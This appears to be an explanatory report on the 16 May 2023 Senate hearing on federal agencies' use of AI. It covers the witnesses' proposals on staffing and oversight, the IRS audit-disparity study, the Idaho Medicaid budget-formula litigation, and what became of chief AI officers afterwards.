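# The May 2023 Senate Homeland Security Hearing "Artificial Intelligence in Government"

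## The hearing and the federal rules on AI in May 2023

"Artificial Intelligence in Government" was a hearing held on 16 May 2023 by the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which oversees the running of the federal government. It dealt with how federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) and what rules should govern that use. Agencies already used AI for a wide range of tasks. In *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker*, Parker (2023), one of the witnesses, mentioned processing paperwork, answering the public through chatbots, detecting cyberattacks, predicting hurricane paths and mapping the nation's forests. The harder questions at the hearing concerned systems that help make decisions about individuals or monitor what people say, and whether agencies had the staff and rules to handle them.

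Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the committee. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, was its ranking member, meaning the senior member of the minority party. (The two have since changed places.) The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023), the official page for the hearing, lists five witnesses:

- Richard Eppink, of counsel to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho Foundation.
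- Taka Ariga, chief data scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.
- Lynne Parker, associate vice chancellor at the University of Tennessee and director of its AI initiative. She had been the first director of the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinates federal AI research, education and workforce policy.
- Daniel Ho, professor at Stanford Law School.
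- Jacob Siegel, a writer.

This was the second in a series of hearings on AI that Peters had planned. The first, on 8 March 2023, covered the technology's risks and opportunities in general, and its printed record is the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The record of the May hearing is S. Hrg. 118-686. Witnesses filed prepared testimony and then answered senators' questions aloud. *Oversight of AI* (2023), a client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn, summarises the spoken exchanges. Sharan Sawlani of a software trade association remarked that most attention that day was on Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who was testifying to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.

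### The rules in force

By May 2023, Congress had passed three laws on how agencies buy and use AI, and President Trump had issued an executive order. All four were binding, although a later president could revoke the order.

Executive Order 13960, issued on 3 December 2020, set out principles for trustworthy AI in government. It required each agency to name an official responsible for AI and to compile an inventory of its AI use cases every year. Agencies must share these inventories with each other and, where law and practicality allow, with the public. Parker counted twenty departments and agencies that had catalogued their uses by 10 May 2023, almost two and a half years after the order.

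The AI in Government Act of 2020 became law on 27 December of that year. It created an AI Center of Excellence in the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing and property agency, to help other agencies adopt the technology. It also required the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal employment policy, to establish or update a job category for AI work. Its most important provision required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to agencies, to send every agency head a memorandum on acquiring and using AI. Section 104 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Guidance for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave OMB 270 days to do this, until September 2021.

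The next law dealt with procurement, the government's purchase of goods and services from outside suppliers. Peters had sponsored it with Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, as the Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Bill Would Require AI Training for Federal Acquisition Professionals* (2021) reported that, under the bill as introduced, OMB would work with experts inside and outside government on a course to teach federal buyers what AI could do and where it could go wrong.

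The Advancing American AI Act followed on 23 December 2022. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, made the inventories a legal requirement. OMB had 60 days to require each agency to start an inventory of its current and planned AI uses, and agencies had to maintain them for five years. The act also gave OMB a year to find a way to ensure that AI contracts protected privacy and civil rights, settled who owned the data, and secured the systems against tampering. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to write its own policies on acquiring and using AI, a deadline that fell five weeks after the hearing. The act had large exceptions. The inventory rule did not apply to the Department of Defense, nothing in the act applied to the intelligence agencies, and its definition of an AI system excluded common commercial products that contain AI, such as word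 processors.

Much of this depended on OMB's memorandum, which was supposed to turn general principles into instructions that an agency could follow. On the day of the hearing it was almost twenty months late. The White House had announced on 4 May that OMB would publish a draft for comment that summer, and Parker told the committee in writing that the lack of overarching guidance was slowing responsible adoption. (The final memorandum came in March 2024, and OMB (2024) rested its authority on the 2020 and 2022 acts.)

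In the meantime, agencies had a legal duty to list their AI systems, but the fullest advice on running them safely was in two non-binding documents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, as the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required. The framework explains how to find and manage the risks of an AI system, from design to daily use. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), concentrates on systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services.

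### Peters's case

In *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, Peters (2023) began with the benefits of AI. He said agencies were using it to provide services more efficiently, assess security threats and relieve staff of routine work, and he wanted them to be able to adopt more of it. He also said American leadership in AI, in government as well as in business, mattered for the country's competitiveness.

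In his statement, Peters then raised four concerns. The first was bias, for which he cited a study of tax audits. The second was that AI systems often reach conclusions that even their engineers cannot explain, so people may struggle to learn why a decision went against them, or may not know that AI was involved. He gave the example of disability benefits, saying that at least a dozen states had used algorithms to decide eligibility and that thousands of people had lost help that let them live independently, with little chance to understand or appeal the decision. (Eppink had fought Idaho's Medicaid formulas in court.) The third was privacy, since existing laws were not written for the amount of data that AI systems can gather. The fourth was that federal staff lacked the training to buy and supervise these systems.

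In his statement, Peters pointed to inventories, continuing audits of accuracy and effectiveness, and standards for the systems that government buys as remedies. He did not commit to a general AI law. According to Gibson Dunn, he told reporters afterwards that Congress should be deliberate and take its time, though he acknowledged the calls for clear lines of accountability.

### The study of tax audits

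Peters's example of bias came from work by Ho, one of the witnesses. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists Ho as one of two supervising authors, and the team included economists from the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023) announced the first version of the paper in January 2023, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in 2025. The details here follow the July 2024 version, which has the same headline range as the announcement.

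The study used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, the roughly 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. The random audits matter because ordinary ones reveal errors only on the returns the IRS picked.

The IRS does not record race, so the authors had to estimate it. For each return they worked out the probability *b* that the main filer was Black, using first name (F), surname (S) and census block group (G), a neighbourhood of 600 to 3,000 people. By Bayes' rule, and on the assumption that the three clues are independent of one another within each racial group,

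*b* = Pr(F | Black) × Pr(S | Black) × Pr(G | Black) × Pr(Black) ÷ T

where T is the product on the top line plus the matching product for non-Black people. The independence assumption is strong and probably false in places, as the authors admit, but they got similar results from geography alone, which does not need it.

They then measured the gap in audit rates in two ways that err in opposite directions. The first weights each return by *b* to calculate the audit rate for Black taxpayers, and by 1 − *b* to calculate the rate for everyone else. This estimate is too low if, among people with the same *b*, Black taxpayers face more audits. The second estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted to audits against *b*. It is too high if, among people of the same race, audits increase with *b*. The team checked both conditions in about 2.5 million records matched to North Carolina's voter rolls,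 where people state their own race. Both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. On the lower estimate, the audit rates were 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 percentage points. The higher estimate of the difference is 1.34 points.

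Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment through the tax system to low- and middle-income workers. Among claimants alone, the lower estimate puts the audit rates at 3.00% for Black taxpayers and 1.04% for non-Black taxpayers, so the gap was not simply a result of more Black taxpayers claiming the credit. About three quarters of the audited EITC returns came from the Dependent Database, a program that flags returns using rules and risk scores, with no human review at the selection step. It is an automated decision system in the broad sense of a computerised procedure, simple or complex, that makes or shapes a decision about a person. It does not use race as an input. Differences in unpaid tax could not explain the gap, since Black claimants faced more audits than non-Black claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

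The choice of what to look for did explain much of it. The study used the random audits to simulate different ways of ranking EITC returns, each time selecting about 1.45% of them, the same share that the IRS actually audited.

| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| True total of underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
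| Predicted total of underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True overclaimed refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted overclaimed refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The government pays refundable credits even to people who owe no tax, and public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for catching people who wrongly claim them. The usual mistake is claiming a child who does not qualify, which was more common on Black claimants' returns. But the largest sums of unpaid tax came from business owners who hid so much income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these owners were disproportionately non-Black. The actual selection program is confidential, so the simulation is indirect evidence, but the row for predicted credits is very close to what the IRS did.

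The IRS has a practical reason to prefer the easier target, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost $369.70 on average, against $23.09 for other EITC returns. But in the simulation, audits selected by the model aimed at all unpaid tax found about $10,200 each, compared with about $6,000 for the model aimed at credits. The added cost is small next to the added tax. Examiners' time is the tighter limit, and according to the study, a switch might mean fewer EITC audits, at least at first.

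Some accounts at the time were less precise than the paper. In his prepared text, Peters called the algorithm "erroneously more likely to recommend Black taxpayers than white taxpayers". The paper compared Black taxpayers with all non-Black taxpayers, a group that included people who identify as Hispanic or multiracial. The main cause of the disparity was a policy on what to pursue, which a search for software errors could easily have missed. Gibson Dunn's summary of the hearing gives the disparity as "five times", rounding up the top of the paper's range and omitting the bottom.

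The IRS had responded the day before the hearing. *Werfel, Wyden Discuss Fixing Racial Disparities in Audit Rates* (Werfel and Wyden, 2023) includes the agency's letter and Senator Wyden's reply. Daniel Werfel, the IRS commissioner, wrote that initial internal findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would suggest, but he stressed that any estimate by race is uncertain. He promised changes before the next filing season and said the agency was looking at selecting returns for audit based on broader tax issues instead of EITC overpayments. Peters had a point that the government was ill prepared to notice the problem, since it had no data on race to check and outside researchers had helped to find the disparity.

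### The AI Leadership Training Act

Five days before the hearing, Peters and Mike Braun, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 1564, the AI Leadership Training Act, to address the lack of training. Existing law already provided for training staff who buy AI, and the bill would extend training to the managers and supervisors above them. According to the committee's report on the bill, *AI Leadership Training Act* (2023), the Office of Personnel Management would provide yearly training on what AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them, and the federal rules on buying, testing and auditing it. The office would update the course every two years, and the programme would end after ten. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $10 million through 2028, including five full-time staff.

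The committee took up the bill on 17 May, the day after the hearing. Peters had negotiated changes with Paul, so the training would also cover the use of AI for censorship and surveillance, and the risks to First Amendment rights to free speech and Fourth Amendment protections against unreasonable searches. Congress could also ask who had written any part of the course, and the office would have 14 days to answer. Paul also proposed requiring GAO to report on all censorship and surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security. The committee rejected that amendment by 9 votes to 6, then approved the bill by 9 to 1, with Paul the only senator present to vote against it.

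The committee's report placed the bill on the Senate's calendar on 2 November 2023, but it went no further. The Lobby News' *AI Leadership Training Act* records no passage in either chamber, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

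## The case for stronger agencies: Parker, Ho and Ariga

In their testimony, Parker, Ho and Ariga largely agreed that agencies used AI badly, or failed to use it where it would help, because they lacked officials in charge of it, staff who understood it and clear guidance from the White House. Ho said, "Government cannot govern AI if it doesn't understand AI," according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

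The case for putting staff and leadership first is that every safeguard needs somebody able to apply it. An agency cannot list its AI systems unless someone there recognises them. A contractual promise of accuracy is worth little if nobody in the government can test the product. Even the IRS needed outside researchers to help measure the racial gap in its audits. Doing without AI also has drawbacks, including longer waits for people who need a decision.

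*Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (Ho, 2023) uses the Social Security Administration to show what a capable agency could do. The agency's judges can hear more than half a million disability appeals a year. In one pilot, it used AI to reorder cases by similarity so that adjudicators could learn one complex area of law at a time. The agency reported that processing time fell by 12% and that administrative appeal judges sent 7.5% fewer cases back to attorneys.

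Both figures come from the agency itself, and Ho's testimony describes no comparison group, so some of the gain may reflect who participated or which cases they received. Fewer returned cases are also only a rough sign of accuracy, since they show agreement within the agency, not whether claimants got the right answer. Ho stressed how long the groundwork had taken. The agency began investing in data and software in the 1990s, which eventually led to a tool that checks draft decisions for about 30 errors.

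### Matching oversight to risk

Parker began with the variety of AI uses in the agencies' inventories and argued for oversight in proportion to risk. A program that schedules maintenance and one that affects a person's benefits may both count as AI, but rules strict enough to protect people from the second would needlessly slow the first. She asked Congress to make agencies use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which was voluntary, whenever they designed, bought or ran an AI system. Each use would start with a standard risk assessment, and any use with more than insignificant risk would get further scrutiny. Agencies could begin at once, without waiting for OMB.

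She also wanted every agency to publish an AI strategy covering both research and daily operations, and to revise it regularly, for example every three years. These steps would help an agency sort its systems but would not specify what it had to do about the dangerous ones. Parker left most of that to OMB's overdue guidance.

Ariga described a way to check an agency's work, the AI Accountability Framework that GAO published in June 2021 after a forum with 23 experts and a literature review. His written testimony sets out the framework's four principles. GAO divides each principle into practices and gives auditors questions and procedures for each. The table rewords one practice from each principle as a question.

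| Principle | What it covers | A question an auditor could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who manages and oversees the system | Who is responsible for this system, and who has the authority to correct it? |
| Data | Whether the data are sound and suit the purpose | How did the agency check that the data used to build the model were reliable? |
| Performance | Whether the results serve the programme's aims | What procedures do staff follow when they supervise the system's output? |
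| Monitoring | Whether the system stays reliable over time | How far may the data or the model drift from their original state before the agency steps in? |

GAO cannot order agencies to adopt the framework, but because the questions are published, agencies can know in advance what evidence to keep. Ariga also testified that experts at the forum had raised two obstacles: agencies lacked technical expertise, and they often had limited access to key information about systems they bought commercially.

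### Officers and a council

Parker and Ho both wanted a chief AI officer in each agency. Parker proposed that the officer keep the strategy up to date and coordinate how the agency designed, bought and used AI. She said an existing chief information, data or technology officer could take on the role, but warned that it required different expertise. Ho pointed to the Evidence Act, an earlier bipartisan law that required agencies to appoint officials responsible for data and evaluation.

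Parker's council of chief AI officers was meant to lead agencies in how they governed and used AI day to day, a job that neither the National AI Initiative Office nor the AI Center of Excellence had. The council would keep the guidance current, help agencies follow it and oversee the inventories. It would also search those inventories for dozens of common processes that AI could improve.

OMB and the National AI Initiative Office would lead the council together. OMB would bring its authority over agency management and purchasing, and the office would bring technical knowledge and contacts outside government. But the office had been without a director for nine months, since Parker left the post in August 2022. Nashua Telegraph's *Hassan questions artificial intelligence leaders on the government's role* (2023) reports that when Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked about the vacancy,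 Parker replied that having a director in place was imperative. According to Gibson Dunn, Parker also said the country was "suffering right now from a lack of leadership and prioritization". The vacancy supported her diagnosis, but it also showed a limit of the remedy, since the White House can leave a post empty after Congress creates it.

### The Stanford study of unmet requirements

Ho testified that 88% of agencies had failed to submit required AI plans. The figure came from his own team's research, which Lawrence, Cui and Ho later published as a conference paper, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). In October and November 2022, the team searched agency websites and other public sources for evidence that the government had carried out the AI in Government Act and two executive orders.

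The 88% figure refers to 36 of 41 agencies. A 2019 executive order had told agencies with power to regulate AI to explain how they would use that power, and OMB had set a deadline of May 2021. Only five had posted a plan: the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the US Agency for International Development. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section, while Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes it could use to regulate AI.

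The total of 41 agencies is an estimate. The order did not list the agencies it covered, and when the researchers asked a member of the responsible White House committee, they got no answer. They chose the 41 themselves from cabinet departments, independent regulators and one other agency. They looked for published plans, so an agency that had sent OMB a plan without posting it would count as a failure. Ho's word "submit" therefore goes slightly beyond the evidence. The plans also concerned the regulation of AI outside government, so they are indirect evidence of how well agencies manage their own systems.

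Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies that might have had to publish an AI inventory, 168 (76%) had neither their own inventory nor entries in a parent agency's, though many small agencies may have had no AI to report. Among 37 large parent agencies, 21 (57%) had not published one. Even among agencies with known uses of AI, 47% had none.

Lawrence and colleagues confirmed that the government had met 11 of the 45 requirements across all three measures. They judged seven unmet and could not establish the status of 26. (These figures add up to 44, and the paper's summary table appears to have its "implemented" and "not implemented" columns reversed.) The clearest failures were under the AI in Government Act, where OMB, the Office of Personnel Management and other agencies had missed all four deadlines.

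The paper attributed the problem to a shortage of staff and leadership, and to vague orders that left agencies unsure whether they had to comply. Published inventories also had gaps. FedScoop's *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem* found in the summer of 2023 that the Transportation Security Administration's inventory contained one COVID-19 tool and omitted its facial recognition programme. More staff might not fix such an omission without a clear rule on what to list.

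### Chief AI officers after the hearing

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, adopted much of Parker's plan. It required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and created a council chaired by OMB's director, with the head of OSTP as vice-chair. OMB's March 2024 memorandum set out the officers' duties and required agencies to publish plans for complying with it.

Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* examined the results in January 2025. Agencies had filled almost all the posts from within, and only one had hired from outside government. Of 80 officers, 45 had identifiable technology experience outside government, but only a minority of those appeared to have worked mainly on AI. Parker had asked for distinct expertise, but many agencies had given an existing official a new title.

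Publication of compliance plans improved sharply. Nineteen of the 24 major agencies posted theirs on time, and the other five followed within weeks. The comparison with 2022 is rough, because the earlier study covered different agencies and a different kind of plan. Still, a named official, a clear deadline and a list of what to report seem to have helped a lot.

Fewer agencies specified safeguards for generative AI, which produces text or images, than reported having governance bodies or writing guidance. Stanford RegLab, which took part in the same study, counted 42 compliance plans. Thirty-seven agencies said they had an internal body to govern AI, and 25 reported writing guidance on generative AI. Only 14 specified safeguards and oversight for it, and nine explained how these worked. Twenty-eight named barriers to responsible use, most often money, staff expertise and technical infrastructure.

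Akin Gump's *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, a law firm's summary of the committee's January 2024 hearing, describes a witness who wanted government to strengthen its workforce and reduce burdens before adding rules. The witness feared that agencies would apply the new order's safeguards to low-risk uses that had caused no trouble. Parker also wanted lighter treatment for such uses, but agencies lacked the skilled people needed to tell which uses were low-risk.

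President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. A second order, issued three days later, gave OMB 60 days to revise the March 2024 memorandum as necessary. OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept the chief AI officers and their council. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, describes the officers' job as overseeing governance, deployment and compliance. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed making the council the main forum for agencies to coordinate their adoption of AI.

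Parker returned to the White House in 2025 as principal deputy director of OSTP, under Michael Kratsios. Her former office, the National AI Initiative Office, still formally existed that year, when GAO listed it among ten bodies with a role in overseeing or advising on federal AI.

Agencies had to publish new compliance plans by 30 September 2025. FedScoop found about 20 plans and 14 AI strategies across 22 agencies, and many old barriers remained. Two administrations with very different views of AI regulation had accepted the officers, the council and the published strategies. These were among the cheaper items on Parker's list, and agencies could add most of the duties to existing jobs.

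### Purchasing and shared infrastructure

Ho made four recommendations to the committee. Besides leadership and talent, he asked for better procurement and for investment in digital infrastructure.

Ho argued that training for procurement staff was welcome but insufficient, because the programme staff who would use a system also had to understand what they were asking for. He recommended modular contracting, in which an agency divides a large project into smaller purchases. It might buy data preparation from one company, a model from another and independent testing from a third. The agency can then inspect each part and replace a poor one without abandoning the whole project. He said the Department of Defense had shown how to use this method. However, someone in the agency must make the parts work together, which a single large contractor would otherwise do.

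Ho and Parker both supported the National AI Research Resource, a proposed shared system that would give researchers and students computing power and good data. Ho wanted small businesses to have access too. He cited the US Geological Survey's decision in 2008 to make its Landsat satellite images free, which an economic study valued at $3 billion to $4 billion a year. The example shows that public data can be very valuable, though satellite images raise far fewer privacy problems than tax or benefit records. Parker supported the resource because it would train more people to do AI research, some of whom might later work for the government.

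The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the resource in January 2024 with other agencies and private companies, and the 2025 AI Action Plan supported building on it. The pilot gave researchers some of the access that Ho and Parker wanted, but it did not meet Parker's request that Congress authorise and fund the resource itself, which would make it more secure than an agency programme.

### Hiring and cuts

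All three witnesses made the need for skilled staff one of their main points, and Ho called the shortage the biggest obstacle. He cited Stanford's 2023 AI Index, which found that 65% of new AI PhDs went into industry, 28% into academia and less than 2% into government. These figures cover a small and unusually sought-after group, and most of the work the witnesses described, such as testing a product or writing a contract, does not require a doctorate.

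The statistic also leaves out how many of those graduates the government tried to hire. TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI* reports that agencies had advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and that fewer than 3% of the listings explicitly asked for AI skills. Some agencies may have wanted such skills without using the term in their listings, but low demand probably explains part of the shortage.

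Ariga testified that low pay, slow hiring and outdated technology were obstacles. Ho put more weight on the work itself. He told the committee about a Stanford doctoral student who joined an agency, found decades-old software and no advanced computing, and went back to industry. A hiring campaign would do little to keep such people if the equipment stayed the same.

Parker's quickest remedies were existing schemes: the Presidential Innovation Fellows, who work in government temporarily, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and other organisations. Federal Times' *Ideas for AI in government are there. The people aren't, experts say* (2023) reports that Ho also proposed a short training academy for current government staff under the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists. For the longer term, Parker wanted a national framework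 describing AI jobs and the skills they need, modelled on one for cybersecurity.

Ariga presented a more ambitious idea, a digital service academy similar to the military academies. It would train civil servants in data engineering, software, AI, and government rules on data and security. Two national advisory groups had suggested such an academy, and GAO had discussed it with technology officials and outside experts in October 2021. One participant's agency had more than 2,000 open positions for people with digital skills. Participants thought a master's programme might suit agencies better than an undergraduate one, because agencies needed people who could lead projects. However, an academy would take years to produce its first graduates, who would face the same pay and old equipment as other civil servants.

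The AI in Government Act required a more modest step, a job category for AI work, which was already late. The Office of Personnel Management had until July 2022 to finish it and to estimate how many AI workers each agency needed. When FedScoop asked in 2023 about a related duty to report on AI expertise, the office pointed to a new memo on AI skills and said it was still gathering data. Later that year, GAO found that the office had not fully implemented the requirements GAO examined, according to a summary reposted by the Naval Postgraduate School.

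Hiring sped up after Executive Order 14110. The Department of Homeland Security started an AI Corps in February 2024 with a recruitment event in Mountain View, California. When DHS (2024) introduced early members that June, the corps's director predicted it would become the largest civilian AI team in the federal government.

Ho had named the US Digital Service as a model to build on. On his first day in office in 2025, President Trump turned it into the US DOGE Service, the base for a campaign to cut federal spending and staff. In March, the General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house software team. The administration later began recruiting again, and in December it announced the US Tech Force, a plan to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for two-year terms.

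Groups on the right and Democrats in Congress both raised doubts about staffing. AEI, a free-market think tank, asked whether agencies had enough skilled people to carry out the AI Action Plan and noted that roughly a third of its actions had no lead agency. The America First Policy Institute, a group close to President Trump, put hiring AI experts first among the priorities in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. At a House hearing in January 2026, Democrats pressed Kratsios on how the plan could work after a year of mass terminations, according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026).

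Even so, the average large agency reported 211 uses of AI in 2025, up from 114 in 2024, according to TechRadar. This growth is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the witnesses' claim, that a lack of staff keeps agencies from using AI at all. AI products are easier to buy and run than they were in 2023, and an agency can adopt one without employing anyone who could build it. Judging whether a product works well still takes expertise, though, and a count of uses doesn't show how well the products work. The average small agency reported only five uses, up from four, which fits the witnesses' account better, but small agencies also have fewer tasks to automate.

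## The civil liberties case: Eppink on benefits, Siegel and Paul on speech

Parker, Ho and Ariga wanted agencies to become better at using AI, while Eppink, Siegel and Paul concentrated on how agencies could harm people with it. Eppink spoke about disabled people who lost care because of a formula. Siegel and Paul feared that the government would monitor and suppress lawful speech.

Eppink drew his evidence from *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a lawsuit in which he had represented Idahoans with developmental disabilities for more than a decade. The system at issue was a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet, far simpler than anything most people would call AI. Eppink (2023) argued in *AI in Government* that if such basic formulas could raise so many constitutional problems, safeguards mattered even more for complex systems.

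### How Idaho set the budgets

Medicaid is public health insurance for people with low incomes, which states run with federal money. In Idaho, it lets some adults who qualify for care in an institution live at home or in the community instead. Each year the state gives each of them a budget, which is normally the most that Medicaid will pay their helpers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), described how the state arrived at the figure:

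1. An assessor employed by a contractor interviewed the person, usually with a guardian or relative, and completed two assessments. The state had written one of them itself, a six-page inventory of needs. The other was a commercial test called the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised (SIB-R), which scores how well someone manages everyday tasks.
2. The assessor typed the results into a copy of the spreadsheet.
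3. Formulas in hidden cells started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer.
4. The software put the total into a notice, and the person had to draw up a plan of services that cost no more than that.

For one plaintiff, K.C., the starting sum was $24,476.75. Her age reduced it by $3,190.68, her living situation increased it by $8,881.87, and other answers changed it further.

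To choose the formulas, a state employee used software to predict statistically what people would spend, based on their assessment results and past spending. Officials later acknowledged that the plaintiffs' budgets fell suddenly after the state re-ran this model and revised the formulas.

One of those plaintiffs was "Matthew S.", a 40-year-old man who lived in his community with the help of developmental therapy. His budget dropped 35%, from $52,000 to $34,000. The state gave no reason for the cut, though its own assessor had noted that he would lose skills and independence with fewer services.

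Eppink wrote to ask how the state turned assessments into budgets. Its lawyers replied that the method was a "trade secret", so he helped thirteen people sue in 2012. Within weeks, the court ordered the state to hand over the formulas. (A later ACLU of Idaho press release dates the suit to 2015, but the court's case number is from 2012.)

Even then, nobody could explain the cuts. Each official whom Eppink's team questioned under oath said a colleague would know, and the referrals went in a circle. Eppink said in an interview with Stanley (2017), *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, that he doubted officials had known how bad the formula was. He thought they trusted it because it came from a statistician and a computer.

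The court restored the plaintiffs' budgets to their levels before July 2011 and later extended that protection to everyone in the programme. A federal appeals court upheld the original order in 2015 because the state's notices had not explained why budgets fell. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* (2016), the order restored about $30 million a year in assistance.

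### Right on average, wrong for one person

An invented example shows how a formula fitted to past spending can underfund someone with unusual needs. Suppose ten people have identical assessment results. Nine of them used $30,000 of care last year. The tenth used $60,000, because she lives far from any neighbours and needs someone in the house overnight, which the assessment does not ask about. The usual way of fitting a formula would give all ten the same budget, their average:

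(9 × $30,000 + $60,000) ÷ 10 = $33,000

The total is exactly right, but nine people have $3,000 more than they need and the tenth is $27,000 short. Each budget is a limit for one person, so she cannot use what the others leave unspent. If her record drops out of the data because of a wrong ID number, the formula gives everyone $30,000 and her shortfall grows to $30,000.

Idaho also relied on averages in its defence, pointing out that the average participant spent less than the authorised budget. Judge B. Lynn Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics".

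### What the experts and the court found

Eppink's side hired a statistician, a specialist in Medicaid budgets and an expert on developmental disability to examine the system. They found serious faults in the data and the modelling, and the 2016 ruling accepted much of their case.

The state had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and another 643 had ID numbers that matched nothing in its systems. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records. Eppink told the committee that more than two thirds of the records were faulty or incomplete, while the court put the unused share at 66%. The court's counts imply 79%, and its lower figure probably leaves out the records that the state discarded at the start.

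The state replied that the remaining sample was still large enough. But its own analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, so the missing records were not a random selection and the sample could be biased despite its size. He blamed a change in how the region kept its records.

The estimate that the formula failed about 15% of people also came from the state. One manager said about 15% might need more than their calculated budget, and the analyst's figure was up to 10%. The court used the range of 10% to 15%, or 360 to 540 of the roughly 3,600 people in the programme. Eppink said the formulas would never produce an adequate budget for about 15%, which is somewhat stronger than what the manager said. But the state had never checked how many people received too little, and it had not recalculated the formulas every year, although it knew it should.

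Staff had once reviewed individual budgets in a process called reconsideration, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. People with the worst cuts were presumably more likely to get a review, so the formula may have been wrong for fewer than 62% of people overall. Still, a formula that needs correcting that often is a poor basis for deciding how much care someone gets.

### Why human review did not save the system

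The state abolished reconsideration, and the appeals that remained were much weaker. One of two programme managers reviewed the file and could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the 2011 state law that introduced this test nor the state itself defined it, so the managers used their own judgement. People who lost at this stage received no reasons.

They could go on to a hearing, but the hearing officer could only send the case back, not change the budget. The state also refused to let people use the SIB-R booklet at hearings, because its publisher claimed copyright and wanted the test kept confidential. Assessors copied scores by hand from many pages of that booklet, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Without the booklet, people could not prove such an error.

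Preparing an appeal took hours of gathering medical reports and finding witnesses. Many people in the programme could not read the notice on their own, and 859 had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. The state did not pay anyone specifically for time spent on appeals. When a lawyer asked a manager how the state made sure that a person without family or a volunteer could appeal, she replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

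Winmill decided whether all this met due process requirements by applying a test from a 1976 Supreme Court case, *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Due process is the constitutional right to notice, reasons and a fair chance to contest a government decision. The test weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would put on the government. The plaintiffs stood to lose essential care, errors were likely, and written standards would be cheap and might save money by shortening hearings.

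Winmill held that the unreliable tool "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". The state had 90 days to produce four plans: to improve the tool and test it regularly, define "health and safety", let people use the SIB-R in appeals, and find everyone a competent helper before confirming a cut. The state could still use an automated system, since Winmill did not require perfection. He rejected one of the plaintiffs' claims, that the budget limits themselves discriminated against people with developmental disabilities.

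### The settlement and the secret manual

In January 2017, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho approved a settlement in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* under which Idaho would build a new tool with an outside consultant and advice from the people it affected. The court noted when considering the proposal that development might take two years. More than six years later, the parties returned to court over another confidential document.

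The state had chosen the Supports Intensity Scale, published by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. For each of 49 areas of life, such as dealing with people in the community, assessors rate the kind of support a person needs, how often they need it, and for how long each day. The association's manual tells assessors what to consider when they choose a rating. The association sold the manual on its website for $130, but would not allow people in the programme to see it. Eppink also testified that early data raised doubts about the budgets. In one group, the budgets would meet the needs of 23% of people only "somewhat" and of another 23% "not at all".

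Idaho asked the court to let it withhold the manual. In April 2023, while the judge was considering the request, the publisher gave notice that it would not renew its contract. The state withdrew its request but revived it two weeks after the Senate hearing, hoping to keep the tool.

Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused the request on 23 August. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's 2023 ruling in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, the state argued that its new budget notices would include every rating and the scoring key. Dale answered that people would still need the manual to show that an assessor had applied the scale wrongly, and that withholding it even during appeals "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process".

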